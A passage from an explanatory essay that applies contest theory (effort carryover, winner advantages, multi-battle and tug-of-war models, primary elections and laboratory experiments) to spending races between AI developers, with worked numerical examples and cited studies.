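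The effort rate also jumps when the market does. Suppose the market is worth 100 for two rounds and 300 for the next two, with many more rounds to come, d = 0.5 and no discounting. Each firm spends 50, 25, 125 and 75, so its effort rate falls from 0.50 to 0.25, rises to 0.42 in round 3 and returns to 0.25. In round 3 each firm needs a stock three times as large, and its surviving stock covers only a sixth of that. To an outside observer, this would look like a fight over a decisive round, although neither firm can gain a lasting lead in it. If AI revenue jumps after a breakthrough, a burst of spending may only be firms building up their stocks to match the larger market.

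### What a head start is worth

With this kind of carryover, a firm that has outspent its rival keeps some of the value of that spending but not necessarily any extra market share. Suppose A enters the final round with 20 of surviving effort and B enters with none. Both still want an effective effort of 25, so A spends 5 and B spends 25. Customers see no difference between their models, and the firms split the market equally, but A is 20 better off than B in that round.

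A bigger head start does affect the shares. If A enters with 40, it already has more than it would choose to buy, so it spends nothing. B's best reply is to spend 23.2, which gives A 63% of the market. But in the two-round model with equal firms and d at 0.25, A would have to spend 160 in round 1, when the market was worth 100, to have 40 left.

Luck in round 1 doesn't matter later, because firms that spent the same amount start round 2 even. No round is decisive, yet firms spend more at the start. This assumes that an unlucky firm can raise the money for round 2. If investors give up on it, success in round 1 carries over.

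A more patient firm can hold a lasting lead in share because it puts a higher value on effort that carries over. Suppose d is 0.5 in an endless contest, and A weights the next round at 0.95 and B at 0.7. In today's terms, a dollar of effort then costs A 52.5 cents and B 65 cents. A holds a stock of about 47 against B's 38 and takes 55% of the market in every round. If nothing carried over, they would split it equally. Google's advertising profits may let it be more patient than a start-up that depends on investors, which would give it a small edge unrelated to the quality of its research. Dechenaux, Kovenock and Sheremeta (2014), in *A survey of experimental research on contests, all-pay auctions and tournaments*, note that discounting affects how contestants spread their effort across stages, and cite an experiment on whether people allow for both their own and their rivals' impatience.

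### When some contestants drop out

Carryover can raise total spending if some contestants don't get to use theirs. Baik and Lee (2000) studied this case in a two-stage contest that works like a party primary followed by an election. Players in each of two groups compete for a place in the final, and the two finalists compete for one prize. Each finalist carries over a fraction of its first-stage spending.

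With two players in each group and a prize of 100, the same backward reasoning gives these figures:

| Carryover | Each of four players, stage 1 | Each of two finalists, stage 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.25 | 25 | 75 |
| Half | 10 | 20 | 80 |
| Full | 25 | 0 | 100 |

With full carryover, the contestants together spend as much as the prize is worth. Early effort is more attractive to all four players because it would also help them in the final. The two who reach the final spend less there as a result, but the two who are eliminated have no later spending to reduce.

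The result changes if a finalist can also use what its defeated group member spent, as when a candidate inherits a beaten opponent's campaign staff. In the four-player example, total spending then stays at 75 for any carryover up to two thirds, so carryover again changes only the timing. *TWO-STAGE CONTESTS WITH ADDITIVE CARRYOVERS* (Lee, 2001) finds that in a more general model, carryover always raises total spending when players carry over only their own effort, but can raise or lower it when finalists also use a defeated group member's effort, depending on the value of an exponent.

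AI developers sometimes run out of money, though they don't face elimination after every release. If a failed developer's researchers and chips go to its rivals, little of its earlier spending is wasted. If the developer spent most of its money on a model that nobody uses any more, the industry has spent more than the two-firm benchmark suggests.

### Laboratory experiments

Schmitt and colleagues also tested their prediction in an experiment with people. Both contestants could carry over part of their spending from one period to the next, for a limited number of periods. As the theory predicts, participants shifted spending to earlier periods, and shifted more of it when the carryover rate was higher. They also spent more overall than the theory predicts, as people usually do in contest experiments. But they spent less in total than participants in similar contests without carryover, although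 the theory predicts equal totals.

One possible explanation is that people aim for a fixed amount above the equilibrium level of effort, perhaps to feel safe. If that amount is 10, a participant in two separate contests for 100 spends 35 in each, or 70 in total. If a quarter of spending carries over (d = 0.25), the participant spends 43.3 in round 1, carries over 10.8 and adds 24.2 in round 2, for a total of 67.5. The total is lower because part of the extra 10 carries over and doesn't have to be spent again. If people instead overspent by a fixed percentage, the totals would be equal, so this explanation depends on the excess being a fixed amount.

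Deck and colleagues got a very different result when they let only the winner carry over spending. They had 80 students at the University of Alabama compete in pairs for a prize of 1,000 lab dollars, in a contest series of uncertain length. In one version nothing carried over, and in the other the winner of each contest carried three fifths of their spending into the next. Theory predicted that a pair's total spending would settle at about 452 lab dollars per contest with this carryover and 500 without it.

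The students spent far more than that. In the last two of their four series, when they had some experience, pairs facing winner carryover spent an average of about 1,192 on the opening contest and 1,038 on each later one. Pairs without carryover spent about 627 and 644. The theory predicts an opening build-up, but these students kept spending heavily after it. Deck and colleagues think the contrast with the experiment by Schmitt and colleagues probably comes from the winner's advantage, since both players could carry over their spending in the earlier experiment. When carryover doesn't depend on who won, it seems to shift spending earlier without increasing the total.

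Both experiments gave the whole prize to one winner, drawn by lottery. Students in Cason and colleagues' experiment spent less when they shared the prize, so the overspending would probably be smaller in a contest for market share. But there is no obvious reason why the shift in spending towards earlier periods would disappear.

### Chips and research staff

Chips that a firm owns fit the model fairly well. The firm pays for them once and uses them for several rounds, while better chips gradually reduce their value. If they lose a fifth of their usefulness every round, d is 0.8, and the opening purchase is five times as large as each later replacement. The model's main omission is delay. In the model a dollar starts to count in the round the firm spends it, but real developers have to order capacity well ahead, so they have to start building up earlier than the model suggests.

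Rented chips fit less well because firms pay for them in every round. With a long contract, a firm decides earlier but pays on the same schedule. Capacity that it can't cancel works like surviving effort in later rounds. Anthropic's commitments are roughly 100 times its compute and infrastructure bill for the first half of 2026, so its yearly payments would understate how much effort it has already committed. If the market turns out smaller than Anthropic expected, it will be in the position of the firm that enters the last round with 40 and wants 25, except that it will still have to pay.

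Spending on research staff only partly carries over to later rounds. A salary buys a few months of work, and the firm has to pay it again next round, but what the staff learn stays useful, so d is probably higher for knowledge than for the trained model itself. A firm that expects many more rounds should therefore spend more of its early budgets on research and less on small improvements to the current model.

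Knowledge also leaks to rivals, but in this model the leaks don't reduce early research. Suppose 15% of each firm's round-1 effort also counts for its rival in round 2, on top of the 25% that the firm keeps for itself. Each firm still spends 33.3 in round 1. What B learns from A lets B spend less in round 2, but B's effective effort is 25 either way, so A loses nothing. Each firm starts round 2 with 13.3 of effective effort and adds 11.7, so its total spending over the two rounds falls from 50 to 45. Leaks would hurt A if B could use the knowledge in the same round, or if B was too poor to reach 25 without it.

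Anthropic's compute bill has fallen sharply as a share of its revenue, which is consistent with an opening build-up. But a firm that buys capacity a year or more ahead in a fast-growing market will have large bills and small revenue at first even if no earlier spending carries over, so the fall isn't much evidence for a high d.

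## When do firms spend if winning one round helps to win the next?

When only spending carries over, a firm with an unlucky release can start the next round level with its rival. But a firm that sells less than its rival also gains fewer customers, less revenue and less usage data, so an unlucky release can leave it behind in the next round. To see how this changes when firms spend, suppose that only success carries over (d = 0).

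Firms A and B compete for a market worth V in each of two rounds, and A takes a share p of the first. In round 2, a dollar of A's effort does as much as this many dollars of B's:

(p/(1−p))^k

The winning carryover strength, k, measures how much a firm's share of one round helps it in the next. If A took 60% of round 1 and B took 40%, then with k = 0 their dollars are equally effective in round 2. With k = 1, each dollar A spends is as effective as $1.50 from B, and with k = 2 it is as effective as $2.25.

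### Two rounds

Working backwards again, let s be A's share of round 2 and x its spending there. Another dollar raises A's share by s(1−s)/x, so A stops when that gain is worth exactly a dollar, which gives

x = V·s(1−s)

B's share is 1−s, and swapping s with 1−s doesn't change the product s(1−s), so B spends the same amount as A. A still sells more, because each dollar it spends has more effect. A's profit is its revenue, V·s, minus its spending, V·s(1−s), which leaves V·s². If V is 100 and the firms split round 1 equally, each spends 25 in round 2 and earns a profit of 25.

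In round 1, a larger share brings in money twice. One more percentage point of the market is worth $1 from customers straight away. It also raises the firm's share of round 2 by about k points, and from an even start each of those points adds $1 to its later profit. A point of share is therefore worth 1+k dollars instead of one, and each firm spends 1+k times as much to get it:

Effort in round 1 = V(1+k)/4

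With k = 1, each firm spends 50 in round 1 and 25 in round 2, so the effort rate falls from 0.50 to 0.25.

Carryover of success increases total spending, whereas carryover of spending only moved it earlier. Each firm now spends 75 over the two rounds instead of 50, and its total profit falls from 50 to 25. Early spending gives a firm a chance of an advantage but saves it nothing later, and when both firms spend the same amount early, the advantages cancel out.

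The formula only works for values of k up to about 1.9. At k = 2, it gives spending of 75 per firm in round 1 and no profit over the two rounds. Either firm could instead make a profit of about 2 by spending about 12, taking 13% of the first market and nearly giving up on the second. When success helps that much in the next round, the market can't support two firms that both compete for the lead.

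### After one firm gets ahead

Suppose each firm spends 50 in round 1, but A's model is much better than expected and takes 70% of the market. With k = 1, A's share of round 2 is also 70%, and each firm spends 21 in that round instead of 25. With k = 2, A's share is 84%, and each spends 13. The table gives each firm's round-2 spending for other results, with V = 100.

| A's share of round 1 | Each firm's effort in round 2, k = 1 | Each firm's effort in round 2, k = 2 |
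|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25 | 25 |
| 60% | 24 | 21.3 |
| 70% | 21 | 13.1 |
| 80% | 16 | 5.5 |
| 90% | 9 | 1.2 |

Economists call this fall in effort by both sides the discouragement effect. B, the trailing firm, cuts its spending because each dollar now wins few customers, and A cuts its spending because it can keep its lead with less. So when winning one round helps to win the next, firms spend more while the outcome is still open and less once it is settled.

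Only a large lead changes spending much, though. When k is 1 and A gets 70%, spending falls from 50 in round 1 to 21 in round 2, but it would have fallen to 25 even if the firms had tied. Most of the drop happens because round 2 is the last round, so the firms have no future advantage left to fight for.

If another round is to come, the leader spends more than its rival. Suppose A has 70% of the market, k is 1, and two rounds remain. A spends $39 in the first round and B spends $20, whereas two firms with equal shares would each have spent $50. A's share rises to 82%, and in the last round both spend $15. A outspends B in the first round because profit in the last round grows with the square of a firm's share, so an extra point of share is worth $1.64 to a firm with 82% of the market and 36 cents to a firm with 18%.

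### More rounds and bigger markets

Two firms that stay level in a long contest face much the same decision at every release. The table compares four rounds in which the firms are level, with V = 100 in each.

| Round | Effort if spending carries over (d = 0.25) | Effort if success carries over (k = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.3 | 33.5 |
| 2 | 25 | 33.0 |
| 3 | 25 | 31.3 |
| 4 | 16.7 | 25 |
| Total | 100 | 122.8 |

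When spending carries over, the firms build up a stock in round 1 and then only replace what they lose. When success carries over, there is no stock to build up, and winning any round except the last gives an advantage in the next, so the firms keep spending. If the contest never ends, k stays at 0.25 and the firms hardly discount later profits, each firm spends about 34 in every round while they stay level, an effort rate of 0.34. Industry spending is then a third higher than the one-round benchmark at every release, and no single round is decisive.

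Equally matched firms can't all keep competing if k is higher. With three rounds and k = 1, the same method has each firm spending 100 in round 1, 50 in round 2 and 25 in round 3. Each would spend 175 to earn 150, so at least one of them would be better off not trying to keep up.

A jump in market size makes the effort rate uneven across rounds. Suppose the market is worth 100 in round 1 and 300 in round 2, with k = 1. An advantage won in round 1 applies to the larger market, so in round 1 each firm spends 25 for the current market and another 75 for its position in the next. The effort rate is 1.0 in round 1 and 0.25 in round 2. When spending carried over instead, a larger second market didn't change round-1 spending.

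The most decisive round is the one just before a jump in demand, if firms can foresee the jump. If the market instead triples at every release, the value of winning a round stays the same relative to the size of the market, and the effort rate stays level until the contest nears its end.

### Early primaries

American presidential primaries are a well-studied case in which early results seem to shape later ones. Candidates compete state by state for a single nomination, and they spend heavily in the small states that vote first. *Primaries and the New Hampshire Effect* (Klumpp and Polborn, 2005) explains this without assuming that voters like to back a winner. In its model, two candidates compete in a series of districts. Each wins a district with a probability equal to their share of the spending there, and the first to win a majority of districts wins the nomination.

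With three districts and a prize of 100, this is the best-of-three contest described earlier. Each candidate spends 16.4 in the first district, and the winner then outspends its rival by three to one in the second. The leader wins the second district with probability 75% and the nomination with probability 87.5%. Its spending is no more effective than before, but it spends more because a second win would secure the whole prize. A win for its rival would only lead to an expensive third contest on equal terms, which is worth 25.

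With many districts, the first one matters even more. Each candidate spends 17.8 in the first district, about 56% of the total it expects to spend, and this share is almost the same for 19 districts as for 99. In the second district, the leader spends 12.2 and the other candidate spends 2.8. A candidate who loses the first three districts spends about 1/5000 as much as the leader in the fourth.

Candidates spend so much in the first district mainly because nobody is ahead yet. If they are tied later on, they spend heavily again. If one of them is the better campaigner from the start, they spend even less than evenly matched candidates would, because the winner is less in doubt.

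Contestants concentrate less of their spending on the first round when luck matters more. Klumpp and Polborn also model a case where money has a weaker effect on votes, by raising each candidate's spending to the power 0.5. In that case, the first of 49 districts accounts for about 19% of expected spending, instead of 56%. A developer that can't be sure of turning money into a better model has less reason to concentrate its spending on one release.

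Campaign spending in 1980 fits this account. George Bush and Ronald Reagan put roughly three quarters of their budgets into states that voted before the end of March, although those states had less than a fifth of the delegates. But Iowa and New Hampshire also got 28% of that season's coverage from CBS's evening news and the United Press wire service, so the candidates may have been paying for national attention.

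The evidence that early wins lead to later ones is mixed. *New Hampshire Effect* (Mago and Sheremeta, 2017) cites an estimate that winning New Hampshire raises a candidate's expected share of all primary votes by 26.6%, after controlling for other factors. Vanderbilt University's *The momentum myth* (2019) reports a study of the 2016 primaries by Josh Clinton and two colleagues, who found that staggering the votes hadn't affected the outcome. Clinton and his colleagues tested whether voters switch to winners, whereas in Klumpp and Polborn's model momentum comes from candidates' spending.

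An AI developer that loses a round still sells its model to some customers, whereas a candidate who loses a primary gets little for the money spent in that state. The developer therefore has a reason to keep competing even if it has no hope of catching up.

### Prizes within each battle

*Multi-battle contests* (Konrad and Kovenock, 2006) studies two players who fight a series of battles. Each battle has its own prize, and the first player to win a set number of battles also takes a final prize. The battles are all-pay auctions, in which both players pay their bids and the higher bid always wins.

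If single battles carry no prizes of their own, one win can decide the whole contest. Suppose two equal players compete for 100 and need two wins each. If the loser of the first battle won the second, the two would be level, and in a level all-pay auction their bids would on average add up to the full value of the prize. Getting back to level is therefore worth nothing, so the loser bids nothing in the second battle, the leader collects the prize, and all the effort goes into the first battle.

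If each battle also carries a prize of 20, the loser of the first battle has a reason to bid in the second, even though it still gains nothing from drawing level. By Konrad and Kovenock's formulas, it wins the second battle with probability 1/12, and the two players together spend 11.7 on average in that battle. If the prize for each battle is 100, the same as the final prize, the trailing player wins the second battle with probability 1/4, and average combined spending is 75. When the trailing player wins, the players are level again and still competing for the final prize. Konrad and Kovenock point out that such a contest can last long enough for the players' combined spending to reach several times the final prize.

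In Konrad and Kovenock's model, the prize for winning each battle resembles the market that AI firms divide at each release, and the final prize resembles a lasting advantage. The main difference is that the higher bidder takes the whole battle prize, while AI firms can split the customers.

The best-of-three contest is closer to AI competition if each round also has a market that the firms share in proportion to their spending. Suppose the first firm to win two rounds gets a lasting advantage worth 100, and the third round takes place even if one firm has already won the first two. In round 2, the leader's stake is then 75 plus the value of that round's market, and the trailing firm's is 25 plus the same value. The table gives the results for markets of different sizes.

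| Market in each round | Round 1, each firm | Round 2, leader | Round 2, trailing firm | Fall in combined effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.4 | 14.1 | 4.7 | 43% |
| 20 | 21.0 | 20.7 | 9.8 | 27% |
| 50 | 28.3 | 29.3 | 17.6 | 17% |
| 100 | 40.7 | 42.5 | 30.4 | 10% |

The trailing firm spends a third as much as the leader when there is no market, and 71% as much when the market is as large as the lasting advantage. The gap narrows because both firms are then competing mostly for the same customers in this round.

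Early spending therefore depends greatly on how large a firm expects the lasting advantage to be relative to each round's sales, and firms may disagree about this. A developer that expects to automate AI research soon might value a permanent lead far more than current sales, and would then spend heavily early, more like a presidential candidate in the New Hampshire primary. A developer that expects rivals to copy its models within months should care mostly about this round's sales.

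### Laboratory tests

Mago and Sheremeta tested Klumpp and Polborn's model with 144 undergraduates at Chapman University. In 12 sessions of 20 periods, a computer paired students at random to compete for a prize of 100 francs, worth $4, which went to whoever won two of three battles. In half of the sessions the battles took place one after another, and in the other half students chose their spending on all three at once. In both versions, a student's chance of winning a battle was their share of the total spending on it.

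The students in sequential contests did not spend as the theory predicts:

| Average effort per student | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Battle 1 | 16.4 | 22.1 |
| Battle 2, winner of battle 1 | 14.1 | 27.0 |
| Battle 2, loser of battle 1 | 4.7 | 19.7 |
| Battle 3, if needed | 25 | 29.6 |
| Whole contest | 32.0 | 56.0 |

Students who lost the first battle were predicted to cut their spending by about 70%, but they spent about as much on the second battle (19.7) as on the first (19.1). Winners didn't cut back either, so average spending rose slightly from battle 1 to battle 2 instead of falling by the predicted 43%. Students in the simultaneous version spent 40.3, close to the predicted 37.5, so deciding battle by battle raised spending on the contest when it was predicted to lower it.

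The winner of the first battle won the contest 83% of the time, compared with a predicted 87.5%. If each battle were a coin toss, the winner of the first would still win a best-of-three contest 75% of the time, so the 83% is less impressive than it looks. Students who won the first battle had also spent more than their opponents (25.1 against 19.1), and some people may spend more in every battle.

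Earlier findings on this effect conflict. *The New Hampshire effect* (Irfanoglu, Mago and Sheremeta, 2014) reports that first-battle winners were much more likely to win the contest, but another version of the paper reports no evidence of a New Hampshire effect. Both versions report that players spent more in sequential contests than in simultaneous ones.

Losers may keep spending because of the sunk cost fallacy, in which people spend more to justify what they have already spent. Mago and Sheremeta tested this with another 60 students by having the computer pick the winner of battle 1 at random, without anyone paying anything. In battle 2, these students spent 18.7 on average, compared with 23.3 in the original contest, and the losers of battle 1 spent 15.2, compared with 19.7. So past spending seems to explain part of the excess, but losers who had spent nothing in battle 1 still spent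 about three times the predicted 4.7 in battle 2.

The other explanation is that people enjoy winning. That enjoyment would act like a prize for each battle and keep the trailing player in the contest. Mago and Sheremeta calculate that if each win felt as good as receiving the 100 francs, the loser of battle 1 would spend as much on battle 2 as the winner. A pleasure worth as little as 15 francs would be enough to make sequential contests the more expensive kind, since they offer more wins to enjoy.

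As the students learned, their average spending in the sequential contests fell from 62.9 in the first ten periods to 49.0 in the last ten, which was still well above the prediction. They lost 6 francs per contest on average, and a company that lost money on every contest would eventually run out of investors. Still, students who fell behind kept spending even though they had no market revenue to compete for. Developers do have such revenue, so the discouragement effect is probably weaker among them than the simple theory suggests, at least while they can raise money.

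Students in the winner-carryover experiment by Deck and colleagues also kept spending heavily after the first contest. In the laboratory, people spend more to win a lasting advantage, but they don't reliably stop spending once someone else has it.

### Defending a customer or taking the profit

So far both firms have started equal and chosen only how much to spend. An established AI developer can also invest in the next round by charging less now, or decide that the next round isn't worth winning. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models this choice over two periods. In the first, an incumbent developer sells a deployer access to its model. The deployer is a company that builds an application on the model, as Cursor does with coding models. In the second, a new developer offers a rival model at a low fee, and the deployer picks whichever model gives it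 more profit.

The incumbent's first-period success helps it later because of what the deployer learns. The more the deployer's application is used, the better the deployer understands the incumbent's model and the cheaper it becomes to adapt that model again. This knowledge does not help with the rival's model, so the deployer has a reason to stay with the incumbent.

In the first period, the incumbent chooses whether to charge a high or a low fee and how open to be, meaning how much information, tooling and access it publishes to help customers adapt its model. Openness increases use immediately, but some of what the incumbent publishes also makes it easier for the deployer to switch. The deployer stays only if what it has learned about the incumbent's model is worth at least as much as this help with switching.

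Xu and colleagues find that one of three strategies is best for the incumbent, depending on how strong the learning is:

- **Harvest.** The incumbent charges the high fee, opens up fully and lets the deployer leave in the second period.
- **Defend.** It keeps the high fee but limits openness so that the deployer stays.
- **Dominate.** It charges the low fee and is more open than under Defend, because the extra use builds enough experience to keep the deployer anyway.

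The following figures come from applying the paper's formulas to one of its numerical examples, where the deployer earns 5 per unit of use, the high fee is 2.5, the low fee is 0.5, and the learning strength is 0.25.

| Strategy | Openness (maximum 1.5) | Revenue, period 1 | Revenue, period 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest | 1.5 | 7.8 | 0 | 7.8 |
| Defend | 0.45 | 4.5 | 4.1 | 8.6 |
| Dominate | 1.29 | 2.6 | 6.4 | 9.0 |

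Dominate is the best strategy here, although it brings in only a third as much as Harvest in the first period. The revenue the incumbent gives up plays the same role as the extra effort in round 1 of the share contest. If learning strength falls below about 0.24, Defend becomes better, and below about 0.19 the incumbent does best by taking its profit and giving up the second period.

An incumbent facing a low-cost rival may stop competing for the next round altogether, whereas two equal firms with weak carryover spend at a steady rate. An incumbent may also stop competing if a rule takes its advantage away. When Xu and colleagues required full openness, the incumbent could no longer keep the deployer, so it had no reason to charge a low fee in the first period and switched to Harvest.

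The model leaves out research by holding the capability of both developers' AI models fixed, so neither developer can win the deployer back with a better release. The entrant's fee is fixed too. The model therefore applies best to AI models of similar quality, where customers' experience decides the sale. Where a new release is clearly better, a deployer may switch even if it has learned a lot about the old one, and an incumbent would have to spend on research as well as cut its prices to keep the deployer.

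## Over many rounds, does the leader pull away or get caught?

The contests so far have mostly lasted two or three rounds. For longer rivalries, economists often track only the gap between two firms. *Oligopoly dynamics with financial frictions* (Doraszelski, Gomes and Nockher, 2022) models this gap as a tug of war. In each round, each firm decides whether to invest. If only one invests, the gap moves one step in its favour. Otherwise, the gap stays the same.

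Rivals can catch up through imitation, published research, open models or staff moving between firms, which limits how large the leader's gap can get. Suppose A's research adds 10 points more than B's at every release, but a quarter of A's lead disappears between releases. The lead grows towards 40 points and levels off there, because a quarter of 40 is 10. If half the lead disappears each time, it levels off at 20.

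Catch-up also makes a lead less valuable, so the faster rivals catch up, the less any round can matter for later ones. With a discount factor of 0.9, a lead that brings in an extra dollar every round forever is worth $10 today. If a quarter of the remaining gain fades each round, the lead is worth $3.08, and if half fades, $1.82.

Catch-up doesn't determine which firm works harder. Economists call it increasing dominance when the leader tends to pull further ahead, and action-reaction when the follower tends to close the gap and the lead keeps changing hands.

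### Why the leader may try harder

Suppose A is ahead of B and two rounds remain. If A wins the first, it will start the last round with a big advantage and take 80% of a market worth 100. Each firm will spend 16 in that last round, so A will make a profit of 64 and B will make 4. If B wins the first instead, the two will start the last round level, and each will spend 25 and make a profit of 25.

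Leaving aside the current round's sales, A therefore has 39 to lose (64 − 25) and B has 21 to gain (25 − 4). If a firm's chance of winning the current round equals its share of total spending, A spends 8.9 and B spends 4.8, and A has a 65% chance of keeping its lead.

Both firms are fighting over the same 30 of revenue. The difference comes from what they will have to spend afterwards. By staying ahead, A avoids an expensive last round between equals and saves 9, whereas B would have to spend 9 more if it drew level. Rasmusen (1989), in *A Theory of Rivalry*, gives this as the reason why a leader exerts more effort than a follower in every round except the last. In the last round there is no later spending to avoid, so both exert the same effort. (Rasmusen abandoned the paper because he thought too many similar ones were appearing, but the proofs for the last two periods are short and don't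 depend on a particular formula for turning effort into success.)

Budd, Harris and Vickers (1993), in *A Model of the Evolution of Duopoly*, state more generally that the gap tends to move in the direction where the firms' joint payoffs are greater. In the example, the two firms together earn 68 when one is ahead and 50 when they are level. The difference of 18 equals A's stake of 39 minus B's stake of 21.

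Budd and colleagues split this rule into a joint-profit effect, which comes from what customers pay, and several joint-cost effects, which come from what the firms spend. In the example, customers pay 100 whatever the gap, so only lower spending pushes towards a wider gap. The joint-profit effect would add to that push if level rivals cut their prices. If a price war left each level firm with 40 of revenue instead of 50, A's stake would rise to 49 and B's would fall to 11.

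The leader can also gain an advantage if the follower gives up once it is far enough behind. Both firms can then stop spending, so a leader close to that point has an extra reason to push further ahead. This effect is weaker in an industry where a follower can always hope to do better with its next release.

A leader may also gain more from each improvement because it has more customers. Suppose the leader sells to 80 customers at a margin of $8 each, and the follower to 20 customers at a margin of $2. An improvement that adds one customer and one dollar of margin raises the leader's profit by $89 and the follower's by $23. *Investment and market dominance* (Athey and Schmutzler, 2001) shows that this reasoning extends to more than two firms, provided that the firms differ only in how far ahead or behind they are. It also shows that the leader's advantage can reverse if the leader has used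 up the easy improvements, so that the next one costs it more, or if firms plan far enough into the future that other strategic effects outweigh this one.

Researchers agree less about when both firms spend most. In the example, two firms tied with one round to go would each have 60 at stake (64 − 4) and would each spend 15, more than either spends when A is ahead. Rasmusen proves a similar result for his model. *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987) also finds that the leader works harder than the follower and that efforts rise as the gap narrows. In the laboratory patent races in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* (Kassab and Xie), average effort was highest among tied players.

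Hörner (2004), in *A Perpetual Race to Stay Ahead*, finds that competition isn't generally fiercest when firms are closest. In his model, firms invest to secure a durable lead when they are far enough ahead, and to regain the lead when they are behind. A laboratory with a comfortable lead may therefore increase its spending sharply to make that lead last, so a surge in its spending isn't good evidence of a close contest.

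### When the follower tries harder

The joint-profit effect works against the leader if close competition makes the market bigger. Suppose rivalry between two level firms attracts so many new customers that each takes in 65 in the last round instead of 50. With spending unchanged, each makes a profit of 40. Together they earn 80 when level and 68 when one leads, so A's stake falls to 24 and B's rises to 36. The follower now works harder than the leader, and the gap tends to close.

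In AI, the leader could pull away or get caught. Better models bring in new customers, but close rivals also cut prices. The outcome depends on whether the industry's total profit is higher when its best models are about equally good than when one is clearly ahead, and outsiders don't have the accounts to check.

A leader also has revenue from its existing product to lose. Rasmusen describes a 1985 model by Jennifer Reinganum in which the leader spends less on research than its rivals because its new product would replace one that still makes money, while a challenger has no such revenue. In the model, leading now gives no advantage in finding the next invention. An AI developer has little such revenue to protect if rivals' releases will soon make its older models obsolete anyway.

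Rasmusen's result also depends on the follower having to draw level before it can take the lead. If a single success could move the follower from behind to ahead, both firms would have the same amount at stake and would spend the same. With a mixture of small steps and big jumps, the leader still spends more than the follower, but by a smaller margin.

*Competition, Innovation and the Effect of Knowledge Accumulation* (Steinmetz, 2008) reaches a result more favourable to followers. In its model, two firms improve their technology one step at a time, and the firm with lower costs undercuts the other and takes the whole market. Before paying for research, a leader keeps 63% of customers' spending as profit when it is one step ahead, 86% at two steps, and 95% at three. The follower earns nothing, however far behind it is. The leader spends more on research as its lead grows, to avoid later competition,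 but it always spends less than the follower.

Steinmetz then lets research experience carry over, so a firm's chance of success depends on its current spending and its accumulated knowledge, some of which fades with time. The leader now spends less as its lead grows, because a firm that already knows a lot gains less from more research. Similarly, the firm in the earlier example entered the last round with 20 of surviving effort and spent only 5. The leader's accumulated research can therefore lead it to ease off and give its rival a chance to catch up.

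Budd and colleagues found another effect in numerical simulations. The firms' effort at each gap determines where the gap tends to go, which in turn determines their effort. If both firms expect followers to fight back hard, being ahead brings no relief from spending, so the leader has less reason to extend its lead, and the expectation can prove correct. They report that in some equilibria the follower may work harder than the leader, even though every other effect favours the leader. Two industries with the same costs and customers might therefore develop differently because their firms have different expectations of each other.

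### Taking a different path

A follower can also spend the same amount as the leader but on a different approach. Cabral (2000), in *Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect*, models two firms with equal fixed budgets that each choose between two lines of research in every period. If both choose the same line, both succeed or both fail, so the gap doesn't change. If they choose different lines, their results are independent.

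Suppose the better line works 50% of the time and the other 40%. If the leader takes the better line and the follower takes the other, the gap widens with probability 30%, when only the leader succeeds, and narrows with probability 20%, when only the follower does. The follower falls further behind on average, but if it copied the leader, it would be certain to stay behind.

In equilibrium, each firm sometimes picks each line, but the leader picks the better one more often than the follower does. The gap therefore tends to grow, even though total payoffs are the same at every gap and the leader has no extra reason to work. The leader would lose more by being caught than it would gain by pulling further ahead, so it would like to pick the same line as the follower. The follower would gain more by catching up than it would lose by falling further behind, so it accepts worse odds to pick a different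 line from the leader.

The result holds only when the two lines are nearly equally good. If one is much better, both firms take it and the gap doesn't change. The lead must also be large, unless the firms care either very little or a great deal about the future. Cabral suspects that more than two firms would complicate matters, as in sailing. The leader in a two-boat race can shadow the other boat, but the best tactics are much less clear with more boats.

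For AI developers, this suggests that a laboratory that follows the leader's training recipe, with the same chances of success, will stay about as far behind. To overtake, it has to bet on a method the leader isn't using, and most such bets should be worse than the leader's. Rivals in AI also learn much about each other's methods. Cabral conjectures that a leader who could see the follower's choice before making its own would be even more likely to pull away, and that a follower who could see the leader's choice first would have a better chance of catching up.

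A follower may stay in the race only because it can gamble, as in the patent races where a follower that can't jump ahead drops out. *Hail Mary Pass* (2023) gives both contestants a risky move. A follower that isn't too far behind stays in and hopes the move will work. When the move carries almost no risk, it can't produce a sudden recovery, and even a small lead makes the follower give up.

### Paying for the chase

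Followers often need outside money, because they earn less from customers. Doraszelski and colleagues added this to the model by Budd and colleagues. In their version, an investment costs 1 if the firm can pay for it out of profit. If it can't, it has to raise the rest, and the cost becomes

1 + ζ · (1 − profit)³

where ζ measures how expensive outside money is. With ζ = 1, a leader with a profit of 1 pays 1, and a follower with a profit of 0.2 pays 1.51 for the same improvement.

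Expensive finance often makes the industry more lopsided, or lopsided sooner, but Doraszelski and colleagues also found cases where it has the opposite effect. In some cases firms even invest more than they would if finance were cheap. They have an extra reason to win customers now, because reducing a rival's profit makes the rival's next investment more expensive. A developer with a profitable parent company could use low prices this way against a start-up that has to go back to investors after every release.

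### Contests that remember every win

Deng and colleagues study how much of the final prize's value two players spend in total in a multi-battle contest. Their analysis covers any rule for deciding the overall winner from the record of battles. Whether total effort can approach the value of the prize depends on how long an early win keeps affecting the contest.

In a tug of war, where a player wins by getting a set number of battles ahead, requiring a lead of more than two barely raises total effort, even though the contest tends to last longer. By the formulas of Deng and colleagues, if the prize is 100 and a player's chance of winning a battle is their share of the spending on it, total effort is 62.8 when the winner needs a lead of two and 63.2 when it needs a lead of three. Requiring a lead of ten adds almost nothing more.

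The leader usually pulls away because the follower gives up long before the end. Spending on the first two battles is almost the same as in a long series of primaries, where the loser of the first battle already spends far less than the winner on the second. If the leader also wins the second battle, it spends 0.6 on the third and the follower spends 0.01, even if the leader still needs eight more wins. The winner of the first battle wins the prize about 90% of the time.

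Deng and colleagues trace this to a property called exchangeability, which means that the number of wins matters but their order doesn't. Two wins followed by a loss put a player in the same position as a win, a loss and then another win. A lucky first win therefore keeps counting, however long the contest lasts. They prove that in any growing series of such contests, including best-of-three, best-of-five and so on, total effort stays below the prize by a margin that doesn't vanish. Adding rounds therefore doesn't remove the discouragement effect.

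### Contests in which a lead can disappear

Now suppose the prize goes to the first player to win a set number of battles in a row, so one loss resets a player's streak to zero. The table compares total effort under the two rules for a prize of 100.

| Wins needed (as a lead or in a row) | Total effort, tug of war | Total effort, wins in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 62.8 | 68.4 |
| 3 | 63.2 | 78.2 |
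| 5 | 63.2 | 87.3 |
| 10 | 63.2 | 94.3 |

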